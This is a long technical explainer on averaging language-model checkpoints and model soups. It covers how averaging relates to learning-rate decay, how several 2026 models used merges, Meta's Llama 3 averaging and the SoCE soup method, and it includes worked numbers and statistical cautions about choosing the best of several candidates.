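| Uniform (linear decay) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Cosine decay | 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 |
| 1 − √ decay | 0.50, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.13 |
| EMA with β = 0.5 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.50 |

On the 1 − √ curve, the learning rate after a fraction x of the decay phase is 1 − √x times its original value. It drops steeply and then flattens out, so the matching average gives the oldest checkpoint half the total weight. The EMA does nearly the reverse, and the last update still counts at half strength. (*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses "1-Sqrt" differently, for shares that start at zero for the oldest checkpoint and rise towards the newest.) In earlier experiments with real decay, Tian and colleagues had found that the 1 − √ curve gave the best models, so they expected the matching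 average to do well and the EMA to do badly.

### What the derivation leaves out

The formula is exact for the updates that the constant-rate run made, but a real decay would have made different updates. Once the decay has shortened the first update, the model is at a different point, where the gradient (the slope that sets the direction and size of the next step) is different.

A one-weight model with loss w²/2, whose slope at w is w, shows the difference. With a constant learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the weight, so a run starting at w = 1 produces the checkpoints 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, whose uniform average is about 0.469. A second run also starts at 1 but lowers the learning rate to ¾, ½ and ¼ of 0.5 over three steps, which moves the weight to 0.625, then 0.469, then 0.410. The second run ends closer to the minimum at 0 than the average does because its smaller first step leaves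 the weight larger, so its later gradients are larger than those in the constant-rate run.

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, found shares that correct for this. Each update is assigned a coin that lands heads with probability sᵢ. The first checkpoint's share is the chance of no heads, the second's is the chance of exactly one, and so on. For fractions of ¾, ½ and ¼, the shares are about 0.094, 0.406, 0.406 and 0.094. Averaging the example's checkpoints with these shares gives 0.410, the same as the real decay. Wang and colleagues prove that the match is exact for plain gradient descent on any quadratic loss, the kind whose graph is shaped like w²/2 in every direction.

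For other losses, no formula can always recover the decayed model from saved checkpoints. Wang and colleagues construct two losses for which training at a constant learning rate produces the same checkpoints, with the same gradient and loss at each, but training with a decaying learning rate ends at different points.

For simplicity, Tian and colleagues' derivation also leaves out the running record of earlier gradients that language-model optimisers use to help set each step. An "update" in their main experiment is a whole interval of 25 billion tokens, or about 1,500 steps, rather than a single step, so the average imitates a decay that drops once per interval.

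How much this matters seems to depend on window length. Wang and colleagues compared their corrected shares with Tian and colleagues' uncorrected ones on public checkpoints of two models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and OpenEuroLLM Prelude (9 billion). Over windows of about 0.4 trillion tokens, the typical difference was about a third of a point, and the corrected shares were worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. Over windows of about 1.5 trillion tokens, the corrected shares were better in 29 of 36. The largest differences were in mathematics, at 9 to 11 points for SmolLM3 and 33 to 36 for Prelude. Prelude's gap was so wide partly because the uncorrected merges failed to generate and end their answers normally.

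It's less clear that the exact correction caused the improvement. The corrected shares put less weight on both ends of the window, so they also average over a narrower stretch of training. Another set of shares with the same mean age and spread scored slightly higher on school mathematics for both models. The researchers also had no decayed version of either model to compare with, so these tests don't measure how well any average imitates a real decay.

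### Merging against ordinary decay

Ant Group did make that comparison. Tian and colleagues call their schedule warmup-stable-merge, or WSM. The learning rate stays constant to the end, and the developer averages the latest checkpoints to get the finished model. They tested it on Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion weights, of which 1.4 billion are active for each token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant rate, they split the run in two and gave both branches another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One branch followed a 1 − √ decay. The other kept the constant rate and saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens for averaging.

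| Method | Mean of 41 benchmarks | Mathematics | Code | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 1 − √ decay | 62.67 | 57.49 | 64.88 | 53.46 |
| EMA | 63.01 | 58.81 | 64.19 | 54.44 |
| Uniform average | 63.95 | 58.81 | 65.58 | 56.04 |
| 1 − √ average | 64.06 | 59.65 | 65.70 | 55.42 |

The three averages ranked in the order Tian and colleagues had predicted, though the difference between the top two is tiny. The uniform average beat the decayed model by 1.3 points overall and on 28 of the 41 benchmarks. The abstract reports gains of 3.5% on MATH, 2.9% on HumanEval and 5.5% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, which sound larger than the gains of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 points in the detailed results for the uniform average.

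There are reasons to treat the 1.3-point advantage with caution. For each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest mean score on these same benchmarks, and they had more averaged candidates to choose from because they tried several window lengths. About a sixth of the advantage comes from GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, where the decayed model scored 24.8 and random guessing would score about 25. The averaged model also had a slightly higher language-modelling loss, 0.697 against 0.675. Tian and colleagues interpret the higher loss and better benchmark scores together as a sign that the averaged model generalises better, but choosing checkpoints by their benchmark scores could produce the same pattern.

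The result also depended on the data. Averaging and decay gave similar results when the researchers compared them at earlier points in the run, before the switch to better data. According to the abstract of the conference version, Tian and colleagues (2026), the gains come "with the high-quality annealing data".

Other evidence also suggests that averaging matches learning-rate decay more than it beats it. ByteDance's averaged model ended up performing about as well as its decayed one. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared a constant learning rate plus averaging with a carefully tuned cosine decay, in models of 150 and 300 million weights. The final losses were comparable across training lengths up to 32 times what the Chinchilla scaling study recommends for models of that size.

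The averaged Ling-mini kept its advantage after supervised fine-tuning, with a mean score of 64.07 against 62.90 for the decayed version, although it was slightly behind on code. Some or all of this advantage may come from skipping the decay rather than from averaging. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights at a constant learning rate, without averaging, and found that they adapted better to fine-tuning than decayed models did.

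If averaging imitates decay, doing both should add little. Tian and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a decay phase and, in a separate experiment, applied decay to a model they had already averaged. Neither combination gave a better final result than one method alone.

Ousherovitch and Wang found a small gain from combining learning rate decay with averaging when they moved the final weights only part of the way towards the average of recent checkpoints. In small language models trained with a learning rate that fell to 5% of its peak, moving 40% of the way improved the loss, but moving all the way made it worse than the final checkpoint's. When they stopped the decay at 15% of the peak, the final checkpoint got worse but the partly averaged model got better. A developer who plans to average should therefore probably end training with a somewhat higher learning rate than one who plans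 to release the last checkpoint. Li and colleagues also suspected that higher learning rates would suit averaging, but judged the experiments too expensive to run.

### How long a stretch to average

Tian and colleagues conclude that merge duration, the stretch of training that the averaged checkpoints cover, matters more than the number of checkpoints or their spacing. For the uniform and 1 − √ averages, longer windows tended to give better models, with diminishing returns. The derivation would predict this, since the length of the window corresponds to the length of the decay phase, and extending a real decay also has diminishing returns. The EMA showed no clear trend. It gives its oldest checkpoints so little weight that including more of them hardly changes the result.

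To separate duration from number, the researchers kept the window at 80 billion tokens and varied how often they saved a checkpoint within it:

| Checkpoints averaged | Spacing (billion tokens) | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60.33 |
| 2 | 40 | 62.77 |
| 4 | 20 | 63.36 |
| 8 | 10 | 63.78 |
| 16 | 5 | 63.63 |

Scores with four or more checkpoints are within about 0.4 points of one another. An odd result in language understanding, where the single checkpoint was 15 points behind, exaggerates the gain from one checkpoint to two. In the other four categories, two checkpoints beat one by 0.6 to 1.9 points. So a few checkpoints are enough to represent a window, which suggests that much of ByteDance's gain from using 15 checkpoints instead of three came from the longer stretch they covered.

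Lengthening the averaging window helps only up to a point. Tian and colleagues' main experiment covered 400 billion tokens, close to the shortest windows Wang and colleagues tested. The serious failures in Wang and colleagues' tests occurred with uncorrected averages over windows almost four times as long, in which the oldest checkpoints were over a trillion tokens out of date.

### Forecasts, extensions and restarts

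Even if averaging only matches decay, developers can use it during a run to estimate how good the final model will be. Checkpoints from the constant phase understate this, because decay normally brings a large improvement at the end. Developers usually get an estimate by decaying a copy of the model and testing it. Tian and colleagues did this at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, using 100 billion tokens each time. At each point they also averaged four existing checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The averages closely tracked the results of the decay runs, which had required 500 billion tokens of extra training in total. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's developers used averages for the same purpose.

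Averaging also makes it easier to change plans. With ordinary decay, a developer has to choose when it starts, how long it lasts and which curve it follows. If more data or computing time becomes available afterwards, the developer has to go back to the last checkpoint before the decay and lose the training since then, which in the Ling-mini experiment would have been 400 billion tokens. A constant-rate run can just continue, and the developer can try several windows and decay curves on the same checkpoints. The checkpoints do take up storage. Tian and colleagues found that a window of 12 was enough for strong results, which for Ling-mini comes to about 390 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

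Li and colleagues also tried starting further training from averaged checkpoints. When a model continued pre-training from an average, its loss was slightly lower at first, but the advantage disappeared as training went on. Fine-tuning a 15B/150B model from an average raised its instruction-following score from 36.3 to 38.8 and its reasoning score from 32.1 to 34.0. The team could not reproduce gains that large in other models, though starting from an average did no harm.

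A more urgent use is rescuing a run that has broken down. Sometimes the loss suddenly shoots up (a loss spike) and never recovers. Studying this in a large model would be too expensive, so Li and colleagues caused a spike in a 330M/3.3B model by using a very high learning rate. They then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed training from the result. The new run passed the point where the old one had failed and continued along the original path. They compared it only with the failed run, not with a restart from just one of the three checkpoints, which might have been enough.

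## Averaging in released base models: Nemotron 3 Super, A.X K2 and a German-English model

A developer can discard checkpoint averages made to forecast how a run will end, but at the end of pre-training they must choose which weights to release and build on. They can use the last checkpoint, an earlier one, or an average of several.

In 2026, four teams described how they made their decisions about checkpoint averaging. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is a mixture-of-experts model with 120.6 billion weights. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion weights, trained by SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion weights trained by a publicly funded German consortium. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and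 colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest of the four, a mathematics model with one billion weights.

| Model | What the team averaged | Training covered | What the team built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | Checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart | 500 billion tokens | The average |
| A.X K2 | The last six checkpoints | 8 billion tokens | The average |
| Soofi S | Late checkpoints, in 22 combinations | Up to 1.5 trillion tokens | An unmerged checkpoint |
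| Limite 1B | Three short runs from one base model | About 6 billion tokens of data | The unmerged base model |

### Before and after the learning rate falls

Nemotron 3 Super trained on 25 trillion tokens. Its learning rate stayed at its peak for the first 20 trillion, then fell along a 1 − √ curve to a hundredth of the peak. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that, throughout the run, NVIDIA's developers averaged the checkpoints from the latest 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, or roughly 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints. They weighted the checkpoints with coefficients that Tian and colleagues had derived to imitate a 1 − √ decay, and measured the averaged models' mean score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense.

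While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the trained checkpoint at the same point in the run. The gap narrowed once the learning rate began to decay, and by the end the two scores were nearly the same. One would expect this if averaging has much the same effect as decay.

The developers also tested how long a decay averaging can replace, using models with the architecture of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. Averages that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens beat an actual decay, but those that imitated 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. The developers concluded that averaging works best in place of a short decay, but they had tried only one weighting formula and one checkpoint spacing. Another formula, such as the corrected shares that Wang and colleagues tested on other models, might do better over long windows.

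Although averaging had no clear lead by the end of the run, the developers chose a merge of checkpoints from a 500-billion-token window as the final base model. The gain was probably small. If the window covered the last 500 billion tokens of the decay, the learning rate had already fallen to about 6% of its peak when the window opened, so the checkpoints would have had similar weights. Averaging may have been more useful for forecasting. The developers estimate that for a schedule like theirs, it could replace about four trial decays totalling some 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the computation for pre-training.

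SK Telecom had lowered A.X K2's learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the last long-document stages and kept it there until pre-training ended, which gave averaging more potential to improve the model. The team then averaged the last six checkpoints, which were 25 steps apart, or 1.6 billion tokens at about 64 million tokens per step. The whole window covered 125 steps, compared with about 20,000 for NVIDIA's 500-billion-token window, so A.X K2's checkpoints had little time to diverge.

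The weighting is less clear. SK Telecom calls it a 1 − √ scheme and says that it favours the most recent checkpoints. But with six checkpoints, the formula that imitates a 1 − √ decay gives the oldest about 41% of the total weight and the newest about 9%. Either the team used another formula with the same name or its description is reversed. The weighting can't make much difference here, because the oldest checkpoint is only 8 billion tokens behind the newest in a run of about 8.2 trillion.

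SK Telecom averaged A.X K2's routers along with everything else and reports that this worked better than leaving them out of the average. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them. Averaging the routers could change which experts a token reaches, but taking the router from a single checkpoint would pair it with averaged experts that it had never been trained with.

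According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the average was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints. The report's account of the merge describes the recipe but gives no scores for this claim or for the router comparison.

### Choosing the best of several merges

NVIDIA's gain of 2 to 4 points comes from an uneven comparison. At each point in the run, the developers tested three averages and compared the highest-scoring one with a single trained checkpoint. Benchmark scores depend partly on chance, and the highest of three is likely to be somewhat inflated by it.

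Suppose three averages would all score 70 on an unlimited supply of questions, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. Any one of them scores 70 on average. The highest of the three scores about 70.4 on average, even though no average is better than the others. For k equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the expected excess is

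excess = c × σ

where c depends only on k. It is about 0.85 for three candidates, 1.27 for six and 1.91 for 22.

In practice the errors are not independent. Merges from the same run share many of their checkpoints, and they all answer the same questions. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the excess shrinks to

excess = c × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the excess is half what it would be for independent errors.

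Luck in taking the best of three merges is unlikely to explain most of NVIDIA's gain. For luck alone to produce a 2-point lead, the independent part of each merge's error would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is large for an average of 12 benchmarks. A 4-point lead would require about 4.7 points. The lead also persisted across a long series of checkpoints in the constant phase. Averaging almost certainly helped, but a developer who fixed one window in advance would probably gain somewhat less than NVIDIA reported.

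The same bias matters more at the end of the run, where the best of the three averages only matched the trained checkpoint. If chance raised that average's score, a typical average was probably slightly worse than the checkpoint. The chart therefore gives little reason to prefer a merge after a long decay, although the merge NVIDIA chose may still have been better.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a merge with one set of questions and reporting results on another, as Wortsman and colleagues did for their image soups. For language models, this could mean choosing the window on half of the benchmarks and reporting results on the other half. The developer could also choose the window early in the run and keep it. Comparing equal numbers of merged and unmerged candidates would also help, for example the best of three merges against the best of three nearby checkpoints.

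SK Telecom claims that one average beat the best of six single checkpoints, but there are no figures for this. This comparison is a harder test than NVIDIA's, because picking the best of six lets the single checkpoints benefit from luck.

### Twenty-two merges of a German-English model

Soofi S has the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano but was trained on much more German text. Its learning rate was constant for 20 trillion tokens, then fell to a hundredth of its peak over the next 5 trillion. The team held it at that level for another 1.58 trillion, then lowered it to zero over a final 0.3 trillion. The last stage did not clearly improve benchmark scores, so the team chose the checkpoint from just before that stage.

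Droste and colleagues then tested whether an average could beat that checkpoint. They drew on the last 12 checkpoints of the long decay, the last 16 of the stage at a constant low rate, all 13 of the final decay, and a sparser selection of four from the final decay. For each group they tried a uniform average, several exponential averages, and blends of two late checkpoints in which the later one counted for 80% or 90%. They also tried a uniform average of three checkpoints chosen by score, which brought the total to 22 merges. They summed the weights in 32-bit precision, which helps preserve the small differences between late checkpoints.

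They ranked the merges and the chosen checkpoint on four measures, leaving out one merge with incomplete results. Two of the measures are accuracies on English and German tests. The other two are bits per byte, a form of language-modelling loss that gives the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. These are some of the candidates:

| Candidate | English bits per byte | German bits per byte | English accuracy (%) | German accuracy (%) | Mean rank |
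|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average, final decay | 0.4396 | 0.3637 | 77.28 | 80.34 | 3.00 |
| Exponential average, final decay | 0.4394 | 0.3637 | 77.25 | 80.32 | 3.25 |
| Exponential average, constant low rate | 0.4397 | 0.3641 | 77.37 | 80.27 | 6.75 |
| Uniform average of three picked by score | 0.4396 | 0.3644 | 77.29 | 80.24 | 7.50 |
| Chosen checkpoint, unmerged | 0.4390 | 0.3656 | 77.39 | 80.10 | 9.25 |

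(Both exponential averages lean heavily towards the latest checkpoints.)

The uniform average of the final decay ranked first. Its German accuracy was 0.24 points higher than that of the unmerged checkpoint the team chose, and its English accuracy was 0.11 points lower. Bits per byte was also slightly better in German and slightly worse in English. The team kept the unmerged checkpoint because no merge was clearly better overall. They had also already used that checkpoint for their main evaluation and as the starting point for long-document training.

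The ranks make the candidates look further apart than they are. The chosen checkpoint's mean rank of 9.25 over four measures gives a total of 37. If it came first on both English measures, its two German ranks add up to 35, an average of 17.5 out of 22. Yet it was a quarter of a point behind the leader in German accuracy.

Luck could account for that quarter of a point. If the 22 candidates were equally good, an independent error of about 0.13 points in each score would be enough for the best of them to lead by 0.24. Luck among the merges doesn't so easily explain why most of them seem to have beaten the checkpoint in German. But all the merges were compared with the same checkpoint, so if it happened to score a little low in German and a little high in English, they would all show the same small gain in German and the same small loss in English. The checkpoint's scores may also contain some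 luck, because the team used this benchmark suite to choose it.

The two top-ranked merges also don't isolate the effect of averaging, because they include checkpoints trained for up to 0.3 trillion tokens more than the chosen checkpoint, at a falling learning rate. The exponential average from the constant low-rate stage is a cleaner comparison, since the last of its 16 ingredients is the chosen checkpoint itself. It scored 0.17 points higher than that checkpoint in German accuracy and 0.02 lower in English, so averaging had little effect at this low learning rate.

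Choosing checkpoints by their scores did not help either. The average of the three chosen checkpoints ranked below the uniform average of all 13 from the final decay.

### A soup of three short runs

Limite 1B's learning rate fell to zero over the last fifth of its pre-training, so averaging its final checkpoints would probably have helped little. Prignano and colleagues instead assembled about 6 billion tokens from the best of the pre-training data and some post-training data, much of it with written-out reasoning. They trained three copies of the finished base model on this mixture, with different data orders and learning-rate settings, and averaged the resulting models uniformly. This is a model soup in the original sense, although each run resembles a short extension of pre-training more than ordinary fine-tuning.

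The team tested the models twice on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt ending in a marker that signals the model to reason before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt (%) | Accuracy, reasoning prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8 | 59.2 |
| Run A | 67.4 | 73.0 |
| Run B | 66.2 | 74.6 |
| Run C | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| Soup of all three | 68.4 | 80.2 |

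With the reasoning prompt, the soup scored 21 points higher than the base model. About 14 of those points came from the extra training, since the three runs had a mean score of 73.1%, and averaging their weights added the other seven. The soup beat the best single run by 5.6 points, or 28 problems. With the ordinary prompt, it beat the best run by one point, or five problems, which could easily be chance. The team reports only one soup, made from all three runs, so comparing it with the best of the three works against the soup. This makes the 5.6-point gain more convincing, but it still comes from one soup on one benchmark.

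Such figures depend a lot on how the models are tested. In a second evaluation, the prompts included worked examples, and the team sampled four answers to each MATH-500 problem. With the reasoning prompt, the base model scored 73.4%, up from 59.2% in the first test, and the soup scored 81.5%. With the ordinary prompt, the soup scored 59.3%, slightly below the base model's 60.7%. On the 2026 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the base model scored 16.9% with the reasoning prompt and the soup scored 34.1%.

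On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the soup scored 63.5% with the ordinary prompt, compared with 80.5% for the base model. With the reasoning prompt, both scored about 46%. Prignano and colleagues suspect that their MATH-500-style worked examples suited GSM8K badly and that the soup was more sensitive to the mismatch. The second evaluation didn't include the three single runs, so the soup's lower score may come from the extra training rather than from averaging.

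The team released the soup but began post-training from the original base model. The first post-training stage was distillation, in which the model learned to match the token probabilities of a larger model. At the end of this stage, they averaged the last five checkpoints. After two runs of reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on solutions in areas where it was weak, then averaged the result with the model from before the fine-tuning. They repeated the fine-tuning and averaging, starting from the first average, and used the second average to begin the final run of reinforcement learning. They found that this averaging balanced the new abilities with the behaviour the model had learned through reinforcement learning.

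## Meta's averaging at each stage of Llama 3, and its later study of soups

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the models that Meta released in July 2024 as Llama 3.1. The largest is a dense model with 405 billion weights, about 400 times the size of Limite 1B, which came two years later. Meta averaged checkpoints at the end of its pre-training, then averaged reward models, SFT models and preference-trained models in post-training. The paper describes the language model's averaging in two sentences. A study of soups that Meta researchers published in November 2025 gives far more detail, but it covers other models.

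### What Meta disclosed about Llama 3

Pre-training covered 15.6 trillion tokens. At the end, Meta lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, increased the share of its best data, and averaged checkpoints from this annealing phase to produce the final base model. Meta cites Polyak's work on averaging, which suggests it weighted the checkpoints equally, but it doesn't state the weights, the number of checkpoints or their spacing.

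Meta says the phase lasted only 40 million tokens, or about 300 sequences at the 128,000-token length that the model was training on by then. SK Telecom used more tokens than that in a single step of A.X K2, and with a similar batch size Meta would have had hardly any checkpoints to average. The figure may be a misprint for 40 billion, the length of some trial annealing runs that Meta used to judge new data. Whatever the length, the results from Nemotron 3 Super and Soofi S suggest that averaging gained little if most of the checkpoints came from late in the decay.

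In post-training, Meta averaged models from experiments with "various versions of data or hyperparameters" at each of three stages: reward modelling, SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). These averages are model soups if the runs at each stage started from the same weights. Meta doesn't say how many models went into each soup, whether they were weighted equally, or whether it left any out. It also doesn't compare the soups with the best single run, so readers can't tell how much averaging helped, if at all.

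*A recipe for frontier model post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects on how large developers tune their models, lists model averaging among several details that bring "marginal gains on performance". This is an informed outsider's judgment rather than a measurement. The article attributes more of the progress to data filtering and repeated rounds of training.

Meta was more specific about its experiments with images. It trained an adapter, a set of extra layers that feed pictures into the language model, and tuned it many times with different learning rates, weight-decay settings and random subsets of the data. It then ranked the resulting models, averaged the top K, and chose the K whose average scored highest. Meta found that the averages consistently beat the best single model and were less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters, but it published no scores for this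 comparison. If K could be 1, the chosen average could not score below the best single model on the evaluation used to choose K, which is also true of a greedy soup. But this method is cruder than a greedy soup, because it can't skip a high-ranking model that makes the average worse.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, without a reward model. It does need a reference, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training starts. Let r(y) be the probability of response y under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference. The loss for one pair is

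loss = −log σ(β × [log r(chosen) − log r(rejected)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that training raises log r(chosen) to 2 and lowers log r(rejected) to −3. With β = 0.1, the value Meta used, σ(0.5) is about 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, so the model has less reason to move far from the reference.

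The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. To prevent this, Meta added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by 0.2. It also excluded the markers that open and close a message from the original loss. Both responses contain these markers, so the loss pushed their probabilities up and down at once. The team suspected that this made models repeat their endings or stop abruptly.

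β, the learning rate and the choice of preference data are all settings that a team might vary, so a sweep of DPO runs produces natural ingredients for a soup. For the image adapter, Meta also used an average inside DPO itself. Instead of always keeping the reference frozen, the team updated it at intervals as an exponential moving average, and the resulting models did better in human evaluations. Unlike the running averages described earlier, this one feeds back into training.

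### How one round might run

Meta repeated its post-training procedure six times. The round below follows the order in the report, but the three runs per stage and the differences between them are assumptions.

1. Annotators compare pairs of responses, each pair written by two different models from earlier work. The team adds these judgments to its preference data.
2. The team trains three reward models from the same pre-trained checkpoint, each with a different selection of the preference data, and averages them. (The average may judge unfamiliar responses more reliably, as the section on Google DeepMind's WARM explains.)
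3. The best available language model writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt. The averaged reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes an SFT example.
4. The team trains three SFT models from the pre-trained checkpoint, one with extra code, one with extra mathematics and one with another learning rate, and averages them.
5. Three DPO runs start from the averaged SFT model and use the most recent preference data. The team averages their results.
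6. The final average writes responses for the next round.

Nine runs per round would make 54 runs and 18 averages over the six rounds. Each copy of the largest model is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so merging three of them requires a lot of storage, though very little computation compared with training them.

Starting all the DPO runs from one averaged SFT model keeps their weights close together. Runs started from different SFT models would share only the base model and would probably be further apart. Each new round seems to restart from pre-trained weights. If so, an average made in one round influences the next only through the responses it generates and selects.

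Organising the work this way suits a large team. Interconnects quotes a member of the Llama 3 team as saying that people could work on coding and mathematics separately, then feed their data into the same training loop. That leaves several candidate models to average at each stage. Comparing the average with the best candidate on held-out prompts would take little extra compute. Meta may have done this, but it published no such results for the language model.

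### Soup Of Category Experts

*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, November 2025; revised September 2026) does include these comparisons. It proposes a method, Soup Of Category Experts (SoCE), for choosing which models to average and how much weight to give each. SoCE relies on benchmarks that divide their questions into categories.

Their main example is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls external software tools correctly. Among the models on the leaderboard, scores in the multi-turn categories, where a task runs over several messages, have correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, so a model that is good at one is nearly always good at the others. But the correlation between basic multi-turn tasks and "live" prompts, which come from real users, is only 0.07. A single model is therefore unlikely to be the best at both, and a soup might combine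 a model that is good at one with a model that is good at the other.

The method has four steps:

1. For every pair of categories, compute the correlation between their scores across all the candidate models.
2. Keep the categories that have a weak correlation with at least one other category.
3. For each category kept, pick the model with the highest score as its expert.
4. Mix the experts in every combination of shares from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, that adds up to 1. Also try equal shares. Keep the mixture with the best total score across all categories.

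Three experts allow 36 combinations in the last step, and four allow 84. No further training is necessary, but each combination requires a full run of the benchmark.

SoCE's threshold for a "weak" correlation is not entirely clear. The 2025 pseudocode compares the correlation's absolute value with the threshold, which would exclude strongly negative correlations. Yet two skills that rarely occur in the same model seem like the kind SoCE should try to combine. An appendix to the revised version also discusses negative thresholds, which make sense only without the absolute value.

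Maiti and colleagues tested the method on four sets of models. The first three are public models that other teams had tuned, including the set tested on MGSM, a collection of school mathematics problems in several languages. For the fourth, tested on ∞Bench, which uses very long texts, the researchers trained five models themselves on variations of one data mix.

| Benchmark and model size | Best single model (%) | Uniform soup of all candidates (%) | Uniform soup of the experts (%) | SoCE (%) |
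|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 70B | 78.45 | 68.33 | 78.40 | 80.68 |
| BFCL, 8B | 72.37 | 69.80 | 74.01 | 76.50 |
| MGSM, 7B | 50.9 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 51.7 |
| ∞Bench, 70B | 27.44 | 27.44 | 27.85 | 28.0 |

SoCE beat the best single model by 0.6 to 4.1 points and the uniform soup by 0.6 to 12.4 points. On BFCL with the 70B models, about ten of the 12.4 points came from leaving out one of four candidates, functionary-medium, which scored 62.32% by itself. The weakest candidate, CoALM-70B, scored 54.49% but stayed in the soup with a weight of 0.2. A low overall score is therefore a poor guide to which model will make a soup worse. A greedy soup might also have excluded functionary-medium, but the main results compare SoCE with uniform soups, not greedy ones.

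The category scores of the 8B models show where the gain came from. The best mixture weighted xLAM at 0.7, ToolACE at 0.2 and watt-tool at 0.1. "Irrelevance" tests whether a model recognises that none of the available tools suits the request. The fourth row is the average of the three models' scores, using the soup's weights.

| Model | Multi-turn (%) | Live prompts (%) | Irrelevance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
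| xLAM-2-8b | 69.50 | 66.46 | 62.69 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 35.75 | 80.23 | 89.94 |
| watt-tool-8B | 39.50 | 76.10 | 75.81 |
| Weighted mean of the scores | 59.75 | 70.18 | 69.45 |
| SoCE | 70.00 | 74.32 | 77.83 |

The soup kept all of xLAM's ability on multi-turn tasks, even though the other two models were much worse at them. On live prompts and irrelevance, it closed more than half the gap between xLAM and ToolACE. In all three categories, it scored higher than the weighted mean of its ingredients.

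The ingredients' task vectors were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.042. For two such models, the Model Stock formula would keep only about 8% of their average change from the base model. The formula treats whatever two runs don't share as noise, which is reasonable when the runs differ only in their random seeds. But much of what these models didn't share was skill that only one team had trained into its model.

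This may also explain why two popular alternatives, TIES and DARE, failed. Both delete many entries from each task vector before merging. TIES keeps the largest entries, while DARE deletes entries at random. With the 8B models, every version the researchers tried scored zero on multi-turn tasks. In the 70B test, the merged models scored below 10% on MMLU-Pro, compared with between 41.6% and 61.2% for the ingredients. Earlier studies had found that both methods did at least as well as plain averaging, so the result may depend on these models or on how much the researchers deleted.

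### Shares chosen on the test questions

SoCE uses the same benchmark scores to pick the experts, set their shares and report the result. This is the obvious objection to the method, and Maiti and colleagues acknowledge it. They intended SoCE to use a separate validation set, but none of their benchmarks came with one.

In the formula for the best of several noisy candidates, c is about 2.1 for 36 candidates. If all 36 mixtures of the 70B models were no better than xLAM, the independent part of each mixture's error would have to be about 1.05 points for the best one to lead by 2.2 through luck. That part is probably smaller, because the mixtures have so much in common. For the 8B models, the lead of 4.1 points is even harder to explain by luck, and it fits the pattern in the category scores. Some of the gain on BFCL is therefore probably real, though it would probably be smaller on new questions.

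The other two gains are less convincing. The percentages on ∞Bench imply 973 questions, so a lead of 0.56 points is about five questions. On MGSM, independent errors of around half a point in each score could produce the whole 0.8-point lead.

To check for overfitting, the researchers tested the BFCL soups on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In these tests, neither soup fell more than 1.08 points below its best ingredient, which they call strong evidence against overfitting. But the drop was larger elsewhere in the same paper. The 70B soup was about 2.3 points behind watt-tool-70B on both MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. (It beat xLAM, its largest ingredient, on both.)

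More importantly, these tests show only that the soups didn't lose much general ability. They don't show whether the soups overfit to BFCL, which would mean that they do worse on new tool-calling tasks than their BFCL scores suggest. BFCL has no official validation set, but anyone can split its questions in half at random to test for this.

Another result relies less on tuning each checkpoint's share of the average. The researchers made about 100 soups from randomly chosen checkpoints. The soups had a mean BFCL score of 52.75%, compared with 49.85% for about 500 unmerged checkpoints. Because the soups weren't selected for their scores, this is good evidence that averaging helps a typical checkpoint, though it doesn't establish that a soup beats the best checkpoint.

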